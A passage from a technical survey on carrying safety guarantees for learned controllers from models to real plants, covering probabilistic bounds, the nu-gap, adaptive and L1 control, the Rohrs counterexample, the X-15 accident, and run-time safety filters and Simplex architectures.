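| Acceleration | −6 to 2 m/s² | −4.97 to 0.44 m/s² |
| Commanded acceleration | −6 to 2 m/s² | −5.4 to 1.3 m/s² |

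The margins reduce the road available to the plan by 13 cm on each side, its braking by about a sixth and its forward acceleration by more than three quarters. Over 100 experiments, the protected program converged slightly more slowly and ended up performing slightly worse on average than an unprotected one, which often left the road. The effect on learning was probably small because following a winding path at moderate speed requires little forward acceleration. The same margins would reduce performance more in a task that rewarded overtaking.

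### Losing probability at every step

A probabilistic certificate needs a different margin. Let ε be an upper bound on the total variation distance between the model's and the plant's next-state distributions, given the same current state and policy. This distance is the most that the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions.

Imagine running the model and the plant side by side from the same starting state. Their distributions for the next state overlap in at least 1 − ε of their total probability. It is therefore possible to draw the two next states together so that they are identical with probability at least 1 − ε, while each still follows its own distribution. If they are identical, the same argument applies to the following step. After T steps, the two runs are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. Identical runs are either both safe or both unsafe,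 so

P_plant(safe) ≥ P_model(safe) − [1 − (1 − ε)^T] ≥ P_model(safe) − Tε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200 (four seconds at 50 steps a second), the loss can be 0.2, so a policy that never fails in simulation might fail in a fifth of its runs on the plant.

The bound is nearly tight. Suppose the plant matches the model except that, at each step, its brake jams with probability 0.001 and causes a crash. The one-step distance ε is then 0.001, and the probability of a crash within 200 steps is 1 − 0.999^200 = 0.18. An engineer who knows only ε therefore cannot rule out a loss of 18%.

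This loss is also a value for Δ, the difference in failure probability between plant and simulator, which simulated runs cannot measure, however many there are. After 299 simulated runs without a failure, the bound on the plant's failure probability is 1% plus 20%, or 21%. Reducing the 20% to 1% would require ε = 0.00005. For a ten-minute run at 50 steps a second, the original ε gives Tε = 30, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

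The bound is tighter if the mismatch varies between states, because the loss at each step is at most the average of ε(x) over the states the policy visits on the model. Suppose ε(x) is 0.0001 in most places and 0.05 close to the wall, and the policy spends an average of two steps out of 200 there. The total loss is then at most 198 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.05, or about 0.12. Using the worst value everywhere would give a bound of 10.

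Total variation is a strict measure for machines with little noise, because it takes no account of how close two outcomes are. If the next position has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 mm, an ε of 0.001 requires the model's average prediction to be accurate to within 0.0025 mm. Without noise, any error gives a distance of 1, so the cart's lag of 0.25 s instead of 0.2 s makes the bound useless after one step. SPiDR's bound avoids this by using how far apart the predictions are, but it needs a limit on how quickly the future cost changes with the state.

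### The ν-gap and the stability margin

When the model, the plant and the controller are all linear, engineers can compare two systems by how they behave under feedback. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) describes the gap between two systems as a measure of how badly their sets of possible input-output signal pairs are aligned. Glenn Vinnicombe introduced the more refined ν-gap.

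For one input and one output, let P₀(ω) and P₁(ω) be the responses of the model and the plant to a sine wave of frequency ω, written as complex numbers. Sala (2022), in *ν-gap metric*, gives the distance at each frequency as

|P₀ − P₁| / (√(1 + |P₀|²)·√(1 + |P₁|²)).

The ν-gap is the largest value of the formula over all frequencies if the two systems meet a condition on how often certain curves circle the origin, and 1 otherwise. The formula gives the straight-line distance between the two responses after both are projected onto a sphere of diameter 1. Two very large responses therefore count as close even if their difference is large. This makes sense because feedback suppresses such differences.

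The stability margin b describes how much change a closed loop can tolerate. For a controller C, it is the smallest value over all frequencies of

|1 + P₀C| / (√(1 + |P₀|²)·√(1 + |C|²)),

or zero if the loop is unstable. *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) states the theorem that connects the two numbers. If the ν-gap between the model and the plant is at most β, every controller whose margin on the model is greater than β also stabilises the plant. The converse holds too: if the gap exceeds β, at least one such controller fails. In the form given by Sasane (2011), the margin on the plant is at least the margin on the model minus the gap.

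For the cart, the model from command to distance is 1/s and the plant is 1/(s(0.2s + 1)), with s = iω. Their distance at frequency ω is

0.2ω² / √((1 + ω²)(1 + ω² + 0.04ω⁴)).

The gap is largest at about 2.7 radians per second, where it equals 0.157. The controller u = −αd has C = α. At α = 5, the second formula gives a margin of 1/√26, or 0.196, which is the value it falls toward at very high frequencies. The gap is smaller than this margin, so the theorem proves that the real cart is stable. The margin left on the plant is at least 0.04, and a direct calculation gives 0.13.

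The same cart still hits the wall. The theorem contains no safe set and no starting position, so a stability margin is not a safety margin. For the cart with a lag of 0.2 s, released from rest 2 m away, the two properties come apart in both directions:

| α (per second) | Margin b | Does the theorem prove stability? | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | no | stays clear of the wall |
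| 1 | 0.707 | yes | stays clear of the wall |
| 5 | 0.196 | yes | hits the wall |
| 50 | 0.020 | no | hits the wall |

The theorem provides no proof for the gentlest policy, which is safe, but does provide one for a policy that crashes. The margin at α = 0.1 is small because some other plant, no farther from the model than the lagged cart, would make that loop unstable, even though the lagged cart does not.

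The margin and the gap also depend on the units. If the engineer measures distance in units of 20 cm, the margin at α = 5 becomes 0.71 and the gap 0.44. The conclusion is the same here, but in general the signals need sensible scaling first. MathWorks, whose software computes these quantities, notes that the ν-gap is never larger than the older gap, so it can give a sharper test. For a neural-network policy, the theorem covers only a linear approximation near one operating point. It is more useful for the linear low-level controllers that often run beneath a learned policy.

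### Doyle's warning about optimal controllers

In the 1970s, control engineers had some reason to think that a controller optimal on its model would at least tolerate small errors in that model. A linear-quadratic regulator, which minimises a quadratic cost for a linear model and measures every state, has guaranteed margins. With a single input, it remains stable even if the actuator is only slightly more than half as strong as the model assumes.

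Most machines cannot measure every state without noise. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller therefore estimates the state with a Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for Gaussian noise, and applies the regulator to the estimate. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that this combination has no guaranteed margins.

The proof is a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. Let q be the weight on errors in the state relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the noise that the model assumes in the system. Define

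f = 2 + √(4 + q) and k = 2 + √(4 + σ).

If the actuator is m times as strong as in the model, stability requires both

1 + (1 − m)·k·f > 0 and k + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)·k·f > 0.

Both conditions hold at m = 1, but they are necessary rather than sufficient, so the full stability test can set tighter limits. With q = σ = 1, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is about 6% too strong or 8% too weak. With q = σ = 10,000, 0.01% too strong or 1% too weak is enough. Larger values of q and σ can make the tolerance arbitrarily small, although each controller is exactly optimal for its model.

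The cost function has no term for tolerance to errors, so minimising it need not preserve that tolerance. Doyle pointed out that designers had often raised these same weights because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to errors. Plants that are stable without control can have equally small margins, so the result does not depend on an unusually difficult plant. It does not show that every LQG controller is fragile, and Doyle advised checking the margins of each design.

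Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when it maximises reward on one model from noisy measurements. The resulting policy may be robust, but maximising reward does not ensure this. Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which trades some optimality on the model for robustness. Domain randomisation makes a comparable trade during training.

### What caution costs

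How conservative a margin makes the controller depends heavily on how the engineer describes the error. On the truck, a margin of the same form added either 19% or 102% to the following distance, and both settings met the safety requirement in the tests.

*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) compares several methods on a simulated mass that must not hit a round pillar. A spring and a damper tie the mass to a fixed point. The controllers are given only ranges for the spring's stiffness (0 to 3 N/m) and the damping (0 to 2 N·s/m), while the true values are 1 N/m and 0.9 N·s/m. Two earlier methods that allow for the full ranges kept the mass safe, but at a distance from the pillar that depended on the width of the ranges. When the value of the mass was also uncertain (0.5 to 2.5 kg), both methods kept the mass even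 further away.

Measurements taken during operation can reduce these margins. With one of the earlier methods, the plant passed much closer to the pillar once the program used measurements from the run to rule out impossible parameter values. Wabersich and colleagues recommend using such measurements to reduce the model uncertainty and then recomputing the tightened limits. In both cases, the smaller margin is valid only if the true parameters were inside the original range. The method that rules out values also requires the true parameters to stay constant during the run. If a spring weakens with use, for example, its stiffness could fall outside the narrowed range.

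Fisher and colleagues' own methods let the plant get closer still to the pillar, even without narrowing the ranges. They steer the plant towards the behaviour of an ideal model. The margin depends on the current difference between the two, so it shrinks as the plant follows the model more closely.

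## Making the plant follow a reference model

Fisher and colleagues reduce their margin by steering the plant towards an ideal model. Engineers can organise a whole controller this way, in two layers. The learned policy commands a simple reference model, such as a cart that reaches any velocity instantly, and a faster low-level controller makes the plant behave like that model. If a certificate already covers the policy on the reference model, the engineer only needs to add a bound on the tracking error, the difference between the plant's behaviour and the reference model's.

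For the cart, the policy asks for the velocity κ = −α(d − m), which would stop it a distance m short of the wall. With the tracking error e = v − κ, the distance obeys

d' = −α(d − m) + e.

A constant bound w on the size of the tracking error e requires the buffer w/α from the previous section. But the error is usually largest just after the command changes and then shrinks, so a bound that shrinks with it can be much less conservative.

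Many machines already have a suitable lower layer. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) points out that drones often come with good tracking controllers, and walking robots turn velocity commands into joint torques, sometimes with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A learned policy can therefore be in either layer.

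### Simulation functions

Let x be the state of the full-order model, y the state of the reduced one, v the quantity that the reduced model treats as its input, and κ(y) the value that the policy commands. For the cart, y is the distance and v is the velocity. A simulation function V(x) is a non-negative function that satisfies two conditions:

V ≥ ρ·‖v − κ(y)‖² and V' ≤ −λV + ι,

where ρ and λ are positive constants and ι is zero or positive. V is thus an upper limit on the squared tracking error (up to the factor ρ), and the low-level controller reduces it at the rate λ until only a remainder of about ι/λ is left. Integrating the inequality gives

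‖v − κ(y)‖² ≤ (V(x₀)/ρ)·e^(−λt) + ι/(λρ).

To transfer a barrier certificate, Cohen and colleagues require the policy to satisfy a stricter condition on the reduced model,

h' ≥ −αh + g²/ε,

where g is the size of the command's effect on h' and ε is a positive constant. This is the same kind of extra term that Alan and colleagues used on the truck. On the full-order model the tracking error can lower h' by at most g·‖v − κ(y)‖, and completing the square gives

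h' ≥ −αh − (ε/4)·‖v − κ(y)‖² ≥ −αh − (ε/(4ρ))·V.

The function h alone therefore no longer meets the barrier condition. But V is falling at the same time, so a combination of the two can meet it:

B(x) = h(y) − V(x)/μ, with μ > 0.

If ι = 0 and λ ≥ α + εμ/(4ρ), adding the two inequalities gives B' ≥ −αB. The set B ≥ 0 is then invariant, and it lies inside the safe set because h is never smaller than B. If ι is positive, the invariant set grows to B ≥ −ι/(αμ). A further term accounts for any mismatch between the plant and the reduced model that would remain even with perfect tracking.

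The condition on λ requires the low-level controller to correct errors faster than the policy approaches the boundary. Suppose the cart's drive, which has a lag τ of 0.2 s, receives the command κ − ατv. The second term compensates for the change in κ as the cart moves, so the tracking error obeys e' = −e/τ. Then V = e² is a simulation function with ρ = 1, λ = 10 and ι = 0. With α = 1 and m = 0.1 m, the policy's margin allows ε = 10, and the condition allows μ up to 3.6. A cart at rest 2 m from the wall has e = 1.9 m/s, so B is about 2 − 1 = 1, and the certificate covers this state.

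The certificate works from this start for α up to about 1.8, but in the equations the cart stays clear of the wall at every α, because the initial error keeps it further away than it would be if it followed the policy exactly. V depends on the square of the error, so it is the same whether the error is towards the wall or away from it. The calculation also requires the exact value of τ, since a wrong value leaves an error that the extra term does not remove.

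Cohen and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated drone flying around a cylindrical obstacle. An existing tracking controller followed velocity commands computed as if the drone could change velocity instantly. The drone stayed safe with α at 0.5 and 1 but broke the safety limit at 2. They also tested the approach on ARCHER, a real one-legged hopping robot, with α at 0.4. An operator steered with a joystick, ignoring the obstacles, and the corrected commands kept the robot clear of them throughout the run shown.

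When the tracking controller's workings are unknown, they suggest starting with very small α and ε and raising them until performance is adequate. This is a sensible way to tune a robot, but it does not verify the condition on λ. An engineer who never finds λ or ι has only test evidence that the robot is safe.

### A probability bound for cascade systems

Reinforcement learning usually limits the probability of failure instead of producing a barrier function. Rabiei and colleagues prove a transfer theorem for this case. It applies to cascades, in which an inner state influences an outer one but not the reverse. For example, a drone's tilt affects its horizontal motion, but in the usual simplified equations its position doesn't affect its tilt.

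Their policy sees only the outer state, and on the reduced model it sets the inner state directly. On the full-order model a low-level controller receives that setting as a command and tries to follow it. Besides the cascade structure, the theorem assumes:

- If the inner state equals the command, the outer state moves exactly as in the reduced model.
- Both models start from the same distribution of outer states.
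- The expected tracking error satisfies e_t ≤ α·e_(t−1) + β·(expected change in the command since the last step).
- The expected changes in the command over the whole run add up to at most D.
- Changing the inner state by a small amount changes the distribution of the next outer state by at most L times that amount, in total variation distance.

The full-order model then stays in the safe set from step 0 to step T with probability at least

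1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | failure probability allowed on the reduced model | 0.025 |
| L | sensitivity of the next outer state's distribution to the inner state | 0.5 |
| α | fraction of the tracking error left after one step | 0.8 |
| β | fraction of a change in the command that becomes new error | 0.1 |
| e₀ | expected tracking error at the start | 0.01 |
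| D | total expected change in the command | 0.2 or 5 |

Here α is a contraction rate between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the cart's gain. A small α means a fast low-level controller.

The proof refines the Tε bound from the previous section. At step t the two models' next-state distributions differ by at most L·e_t, and the safety probability falls by at most the sum of these differences. An error of size E contributes E at once, αE at the next step, α²E at the one after, and so on, for a total of at most E/(1 − α). Summing over the initial error and every change in the command gives the formula. Unlike Tε, this bound does not grow with the length of the run once the command has settled.

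With the example values, L/(1 − α) = 2.5. For D = 0.2, the loss is 2.5 × (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.075, so the full-order model is safe with probability at least 0.90. For D = 5, the loss is 1.275 and the lower bound on that probability is −0.30, which guarantees nothing.

If the command is a tilt angle in radians, a D of 0.2 is very little movement. A drone that tilts forward by 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees), tilts back by the same angle to brake and then levels out has used 0.8, which lowers the bound to 0.75. A policy that changes its command by 0.01 rad at every step, 20 times a second, reaches D = 5 in 25 seconds. D also describes the commands on the full-order model, where tracking errors affect the policy's next command, so training on the reduced model does not establish D.

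A β of 0.1 is also optimistic. *Transfer Learning for a Class of Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2024), which bounds lost reward instead of safety, gives β = 1 for a simple low-level controller, because a jump in the command appears in full as a tracking error before the controller can respond. The paper adds that β = 0 would require a controller that receives the next command in advance. With β = 1 and D = 0.2, the bound falls from 0.90 to 0.45.

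The loss also depends on L, which grows as the noise shrinks. At hover thrust, a tilt error of 0.01 rad changes a drone's velocity by about 0.005 m/s in a 0.05 s step. L is as low as 0.5 only if random gusts give the drone Gaussian kicks with a standard deviation of about 0.4 m/s at every step, which is a very rough ride. If the standard deviation is only 0.01 m/s, L is about 20, and the initial error of 0.01 rad alone adds 0.98 to the loss. A smoother flight therefore weakens the guarantee, even though the drone is probably safer.

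Rabiei and colleagues suggest training with a stricter δ to make up for the loss. This can recover at most the original δ, so with a loss of 0.075 the bound cannot exceed 0.925, however strict δ is.

### The quadrotor test

They tested the idea on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained the policy on a four-state model, with horizontal and vertical position and velocity. The full-order model adds the tilt angle and its rate. The task was to fly to the point (9, 9) while keeping the horizontal position at or below 9, so the goal lay on the safety boundary and any horizontal overshoot counted as a failure.

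The low-level controller applies a turning moment that depends on the errors in the tilt and its rate. Its gains depend on the natural frequency, which determines how fast the tilt responds, and the damping ratio, which determines how quickly its swings die out. Rabiei and colleagues varied the frequency from 2 to 12 rad/s and the damping from 0.2 to 1.0, and ran the same policy from 100 starts at each setting. Failures occurred only when the frequency was 5 rad/s or lower and the damping was 0.6 or lower, and the average tracking error was also highest there.

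The test supports the theorem's qualitative claim that better tracking makes transfer safer. It does not test the bound, because Rabiei and colleagues do not calculate L, α, β or D for the quadrotor. The simulator's equations also contain no noise term, so any difference in tilt gives a total variation distance of 1. No finite L therefore satisfies the assumption, and the theorem does not apply to the system they simulated.

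The value of δ is uncertain as well. Training applied the limit of 0.025 to the average cost per step instead of the total, which does not bound the failure probability at 2.5% even on the reduced model. The 100 runs without failure at a good setting show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below 3%. All of this evidence comes from simulation, so the "full-order system" in the test is also a model, and applying the theorem to a physical quadrotor would require a further argument.

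### Adapting to unknown parameters

A fixed low-level controller tracks poorly if the plant is much heavier or weaker than its designer assumed. In model-reference adaptive control, the controller changes its own gains during operation until the plant behaves like the reference model. Take a plant and a reference model with one state each:

plant: y' = −y + 2u; reference: y_r' = −3y_r + 3r,

where r is the command. The controller applies u = kr − ly. With k = 1.5 and l = 1 the plant would match the reference exactly, but the designer does not know the plant's coefficients and so cannot calculate these gains. The controller instead adjusts them using the tracking error e = y − y_r:

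k' = −γ·e·r, l' = γ·e·y.

The constant γ > 0 sets the speed of adaptation. The proof uses the function

V = e² + (2/γ)·((k − 1.5)² + (l − 1)²), for which V' = −6e².

V never increases, and for a bounded command the tracking error tends to zero. V also bounds the error throughout. If both gains and the error start at zero, e² cannot exceed 6.5/γ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 therefore takes a γ of at least 650, and judging by the proof, faster adaptation is always better.

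*MRAC-RL* (Guha and Annaswamy, 2020) combines this method with a learned policy. The policy acts on the reference model, which a computer simulates while the plant is running, and the adaptive controller makes the plant follow the simulated states. If a certificate covers the simulated cart, and the real cart always stays within 5 cm of it, a 5 cm safety margin is enough. But the policy has no information about the plant, so if something pushes the real cart towards the wall, only the adaptive controller responds.

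Their theorem assumes that the plant has the same equations as the reference model and differs only in its parameters, whose signs are known. It also needs measurements of the whole state. They tested the method in simulation on a pendulum that has to hold changing angles, with the mass and length wrong by up to 25% and the friction by up to 100%. The table gives the average cost and the typical angle error relative to the reference, computed as the square root of the published mean squared error:

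| Controller | Linear model: cost, error | Nonlinear model: cost, error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, 100 updates a second | 134, 8.8° | 317, 36° |
| Policy at 10, adaptive controller at 100 | 140, 1.3° | 220, 9.9° |
| Policy alone, 10 updates a second | 264, 18° | 322, 37° |
| Policy and adaptive controller both at 10 | 149, 5.3° | 229, 11° |

Adaptation improved tracking in every comparison and lowered the cost in all but one. But these results are averages, and a certificate requires the largest error. An average error of 10 degrees on the nonlinear pendulum would already need a wide margin.

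### Estimating and cancelling a disturbance

L1 adaptive control does not search for the right gains. It treats every difference between the model and the plant as a disturbance, estimates it and subtracts it from the command. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control*, add it to a policy that has already been trained, in three steps:

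1. A predictor uses the nominal model and the current disturbance estimate to compute the plant's next state.
2. At each sample, the controller converts the prediction error into a new estimate of the disturbance.
3. The command becomes the policy's action minus the estimate, passed through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes.

With the settings they used for a pole on a cart (a sample every 2 ms and a predictor constant of 10), the estimate of a constant disturbance in a one-state system reaches 98% of the true value after one sample.

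The controller can cancel only matched disturbances, which act on the plant in the same way as the command. If the real cart's lag is 0.25 s instead of 0.2 s, the difference is matched, because a larger or smaller command can make up for it. A sideways wind on a drone is unmatched, because the rotors push along the drone's axis and the drone has to tilt before it can push against the wind.

In simulation, Cheng and colleagues trained a policy to swing up a pole on a 0.5 kg cart. With the L1 controller, the same policy still succeeded consistently when the cart weighed 3 kg, or when the pole was a third of its original length. They also simulated a 12-state quadrotor, which stayed close to the ideal path when two propellers lost up to half their effectiveness, and when its mass and inertia were two to five times larger. In wind, the controller helped, but the quadrotor no longer stayed close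 to the ideal path.

The quadrotor's policy came from trajectory optimisation on the known equations, so the quadrotor results do not involve a learned network. A real drone with five times the mass would also need five times the thrust to hover, and if its motors cannot produce that thrust, estimating the disturbance will not help. The paper does not prove that the combined system is safe or stable, though Cheng and colleagues expect that a proof is possible under stronger assumptions, such as matched disturbances.

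Sung, Karumanchi and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Model Based Reinforcement Learning Using L1 Adaptive Control*, extend the method to plants whose model is itself a neural network. L1 control needs a model in which the command enters linearly, so they linearize the network in the command around the current action and recompute the approximation whenever its error exceeds a tolerance ε_a. They prove that after the first sample the error in the disturbance estimate is at most 2ε_a plus a term that shrinks with the sampling time. The theorem assumes a known limit on the network's error throughout the region of operation. It also bounds only the error in the estimate, and the controller may be unable to cancel a disturbance even when the estimate is accurate.

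Sung and colleagues trained policies without noise in a physics simulator, then added noise to the actions and measurements. The L1 controller raised a swimming robot's average reward from 248 to 327 and cut the standard deviation from 134 to 7. For a running robot, the average rose from 1,355 to 1,644, but the standard deviation of 713 with L1 makes that gain uncertain. Reward does not measure safety, and Sung and colleagues caution that L1 control cannot guarantee good performance if the underlying policy is poor.

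### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

The proof for the one-state adaptive controller assumes that the plant really has one state. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how little it takes to break such proofs. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives their plant as

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

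The first factor is the plant y' = −y + 2u from the worked example. The second factor represents fast dynamics that the designer left out. They die out about 15 times faster than the main response and do not change the steady-state output for a constant input, so leaving them out looks harmless.

Rohrs and colleagues proved that the equations for the output and parameter errors contain two operators with infinite gain, and traced the danger to sinusoidal commands at particular frequencies. Such commands can be dangerous because, at about 16.1 rad/s (2.6 cycles a second), the two factors together delay the output by half a cycle, so it moves down when the command moves up. With constant gains, the feedback loop is stable as long as l is below 17, far above its ideal value of 1.

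Suppose r is a sine wave at this frequency and the gains adapt slowly. The output has the opposite sign to the command, so the error e tends to be negative when r is positive, and the rule k' = −γ·e·r increases k. The reference model's output y_r moves partly in step with the command, so y_r·y is negative on average. The average of e·y = y² − y_r·y is therefore positive, and l increases too. A larger k makes the output swing more, which speeds up both changes. No setting of the gains brings the error to zero at this frequency, so the adaptation continues until l passes 17 and the loop becomes unstable.

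The original theorem still holds for the one-state plant, and the designer applied it correctly to that model. A larger γ, which is better according to the theorem, only makes the gains reach the limit sooner.

This is a serious concern for learned policies because the policy generates the command. A network that outputs 10 or 50 commands a second can easily oscillate 2.6 times a second, and a designer who would never deliberately apply a sine wave at that frequency may not notice the oscillation. Guha and Annaswamy acknowledge that their adaptive controller does not determine the reference input, but they worry instead that the commands may not vary enough for the gains to converge to their correct values.

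### The X-15 accident

A fatal X-15 accident had already given engineers a reason to distrust adaptive control. The X-15 was a piloted research aircraft that flew at more than five times the speed of sound. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, X-15-3 was the only X-15 with an adaptive flight control system and advanced pilot displays. On 15 November 1967 it went out of control at 230,000 feet (about 70 km) and close to Mach 5. The accelerations incapacitated the pilot, Major Michael J. Adams, and he died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* calls this the only fatal aerospace accident involving a crewed vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

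NASA's later account, *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, traces the start of the accident to an electrical anomaly that began in an onboard experiment and spread to the guidance and control systems. It identifies the adaptive controller as one contributor. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's behaviour with a detailed simulation of its motion and its original controller. They then designed a replacement controller that they describe as provably correct.

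An electrical fault set off the X-15 accident, whereas nothing is broken in the example of Rohrs and colleagues, so the crash is not evidence for their mechanism. It does show that an adaptive controller can make an existing fault worse. A proof for a replacement controller covers such a fault only if the model includes it. NASA did not abandon adaptive control, and the same article reports that the adaptive system planned for its Space Launch System rocket borrows ideas from the X-15.

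### Replies to the counterexample

When a control journal published Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), under the same title, an editor noted that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years and added a commentary. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists a series of robust modifications among the results of that period. Most limit how far the gains can drift. For example, the controller can stop adapting when the error is small, or let the gains decay slowly towards preset values.

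Projection is a simple version that keeps each gain inside a fixed range. In the worked example, a limit of 10 on l would keep it below 17. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that projection keeps all signals bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs' plant, from any starting point and for any command. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues) uses projection for linear plants with more states, provided the controller can measure every state.

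Researchers disagree about how well the earlier replies had settled the matter. Hussain and colleagues describe most of the replies as qualitative or valid only near a particular operating condition, and note that the replies often relied on a command that varies enough to reveal the plant's parameters. A policy does not provide such a command once it has brought a cart to rest.

*Adaptive Control* shows that an adaptive controller based on a one-state model can be stable on Rohrs' plant, but that good performance takes a two-state model. Its rule is that a simple model has to reproduce the plant's frequency response in the range that matters for control. For a safety certificate, poor performance may be as bad as instability, because a bounded tracking error can still be larger than the distance to the wall. A proof of boundedness is therefore useful to the engineer only if it gives a numerical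 bound on the error.

L1 control avoids the drift because it has no gains that build up over time. Cheng and colleagues say that separating estimation from control allows fast adaptation "without sacrificing robustness". Sung and colleagues list flight tests on a sub-scale NASA aircraft and a Learjet. But the loop's tolerance of unmodelled dynamics then depends on the filter, and Rohrs' plant shows how much that tolerance matters.

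Suppose the L1 controller uses the one-state model y' = −y + 2u, estimates the disturbance perfectly, and has the filter K/(s + K), where a larger K lets faster corrections through. It counts the effect of the missing fast dynamics as a disturbance and tries to cancel it. For commands that do not depend on the output, the stability of the loop is then determined by

s³ + 30s² + 229s + 229K = 0,

which has only decaying solutions if K is below 30 per second. Cheng and colleagues used K = 200 on their simulated plants, which had no such dynamics. On Rohrs' plant the same setting would be unstable for any command, with no need for a special sine wave.

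Lowering K to 20 restores stability but weakens the correction. Ignoring the fast dynamics, the controller with this filter removes about 90% of a matched disturbance at 2 rad/s, but less than a third of one at 20 rad/s. The rest still acts on the plant and adds to the tracking error. The one-state model omits the dynamics that limit K, so an engineer has to measure the real plant's high-frequency response before choosing the filter.

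## Correcting unsafe actions at run time

An L1 controller helps the plant carry out the policy's commands more accurately, even if the command is to drive the cart into the wall. A safety filter sits between the policy and the plant and changes any command that it cannot show to be safe.

With a filter in place, engineers can leave the policy unverified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the filter as a function that takes the current state and the desired command and returns the command sent to the actuators. The filter's proof covers every possible desired command, whether it comes from a network or a human pilot, so engineers can retrain the network or replace it with a larger one without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a filter should add to engineers' confidence in a controller, and that they still need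 some confidence in the controller itself.

### Finding the nearest safe command

A barrier-function filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h'(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

The safety filter selects the command u closest to the policy's own that still meets the barrier condition. For most robot models h' is linear in u, which makes this a quadratic program, and computers solve those quickly and reliably. With a single constraint, the answer is the formula that *CBF-RL* uses during training. A robot with many limits has one constraint for each limit.

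If the program has a solution at every state in the set h ≥ 0, that set is invariant on the model. Engineers have to establish beforehand that these solutions exist, because the usual definition of a barrier function does not guarantee it. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026), for example, allows commands of any size in its definition, so a function can satisfy the definition even when the motors are too weak to deliver the command it requires.

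### Keeping a way out

A predictive filter accepts a command only if the system could still reach a known safe state afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, give this procedure:

1. Measure the state and read the policy's proposed command.
2. Search for a plan of N steps that stays within the limits and ends in a terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Among such plans, choose the one whose first command is closest to the proposal.
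3. If the search succeeds, apply the first command and store the rest of the plan.
4. If it fails, apply the next command of the stored plan, with a feedback correction that keeps the plant close to it.
5. If the stored plan runs out, the system is in the terminal set, and its controller takes over.

Suppose the cart can brake at up to 2 m/s², the filter runs every 0.1 s, and the terminal set contains the states in which the cart is stopped short of the wall. The cart is 1 m from the wall and approaching at 1.8 m/s, and the policy proposes to hold that speed. After 0.1 s the cart would be 0.82 m away and would need 0.81 m to stop, so the filter accepts the action. At the next step the policy again proposes to hold speed, but that would leave only 0.64 m, so the filter brakes at about 1.9 m/s², the gentlest braking that still lets the cart stop before the wall.

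With a horizon N of five steps, the filter can find a plan only at speeds up to 1 m/s, however far away the wall is. Wabersich and colleagues argue that a short horizon is often enough for safety even when good performance needs a much longer one, because checking whether a car can brake requires planning fewer steps ahead than driving it comfortably.

The theorem of Wabersich and Zeilinger covers a linear model with bounded disturbances and uses tightened constraints to allow for them. The filtered system satisfies its constraints for all time if it starts in a state that has a plan or lies in the terminal set. The terminal set can be small, because the planned trajectories extend the region in which the policy is free to act.

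### Switching to a verified controller

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor hands control to a simple verified backup controller when the policy might cause a violation. The monitor described in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) can also return control to the policy once the system is safe and stable. The backup does not have to perform the policy's task, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises, so a brake is enough for the cart.

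The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. If it checks every 0.1 s and ignores the proposed command, it must allow for the policy accelerating towards the wall until the next check. With acceleration also limited to 2 m/s², a cart moving at 1.8 m/s could travel 0.19 m and reach 2 m/s in that time, then need another metre to stop. The monitor therefore has to brake at the first check that finds the cart closer than 1.19 m. If the cart has held its speed until then, it stops between 20 and 38 cm short of the wall, whereas the predictive filter lets it come almost to the wall.

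According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the backup in the traditional design stays in control forever once it takes over. The paper's own version can return control to the network and retrain it after it proposes an unsafe command. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) adds checks at run time so that the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. It proves that this architecture is safe and uses it to prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft under neural-network control, even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands.

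In aviation, this general approach is called run-time assurance, and the unverified controller it corrects can be a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

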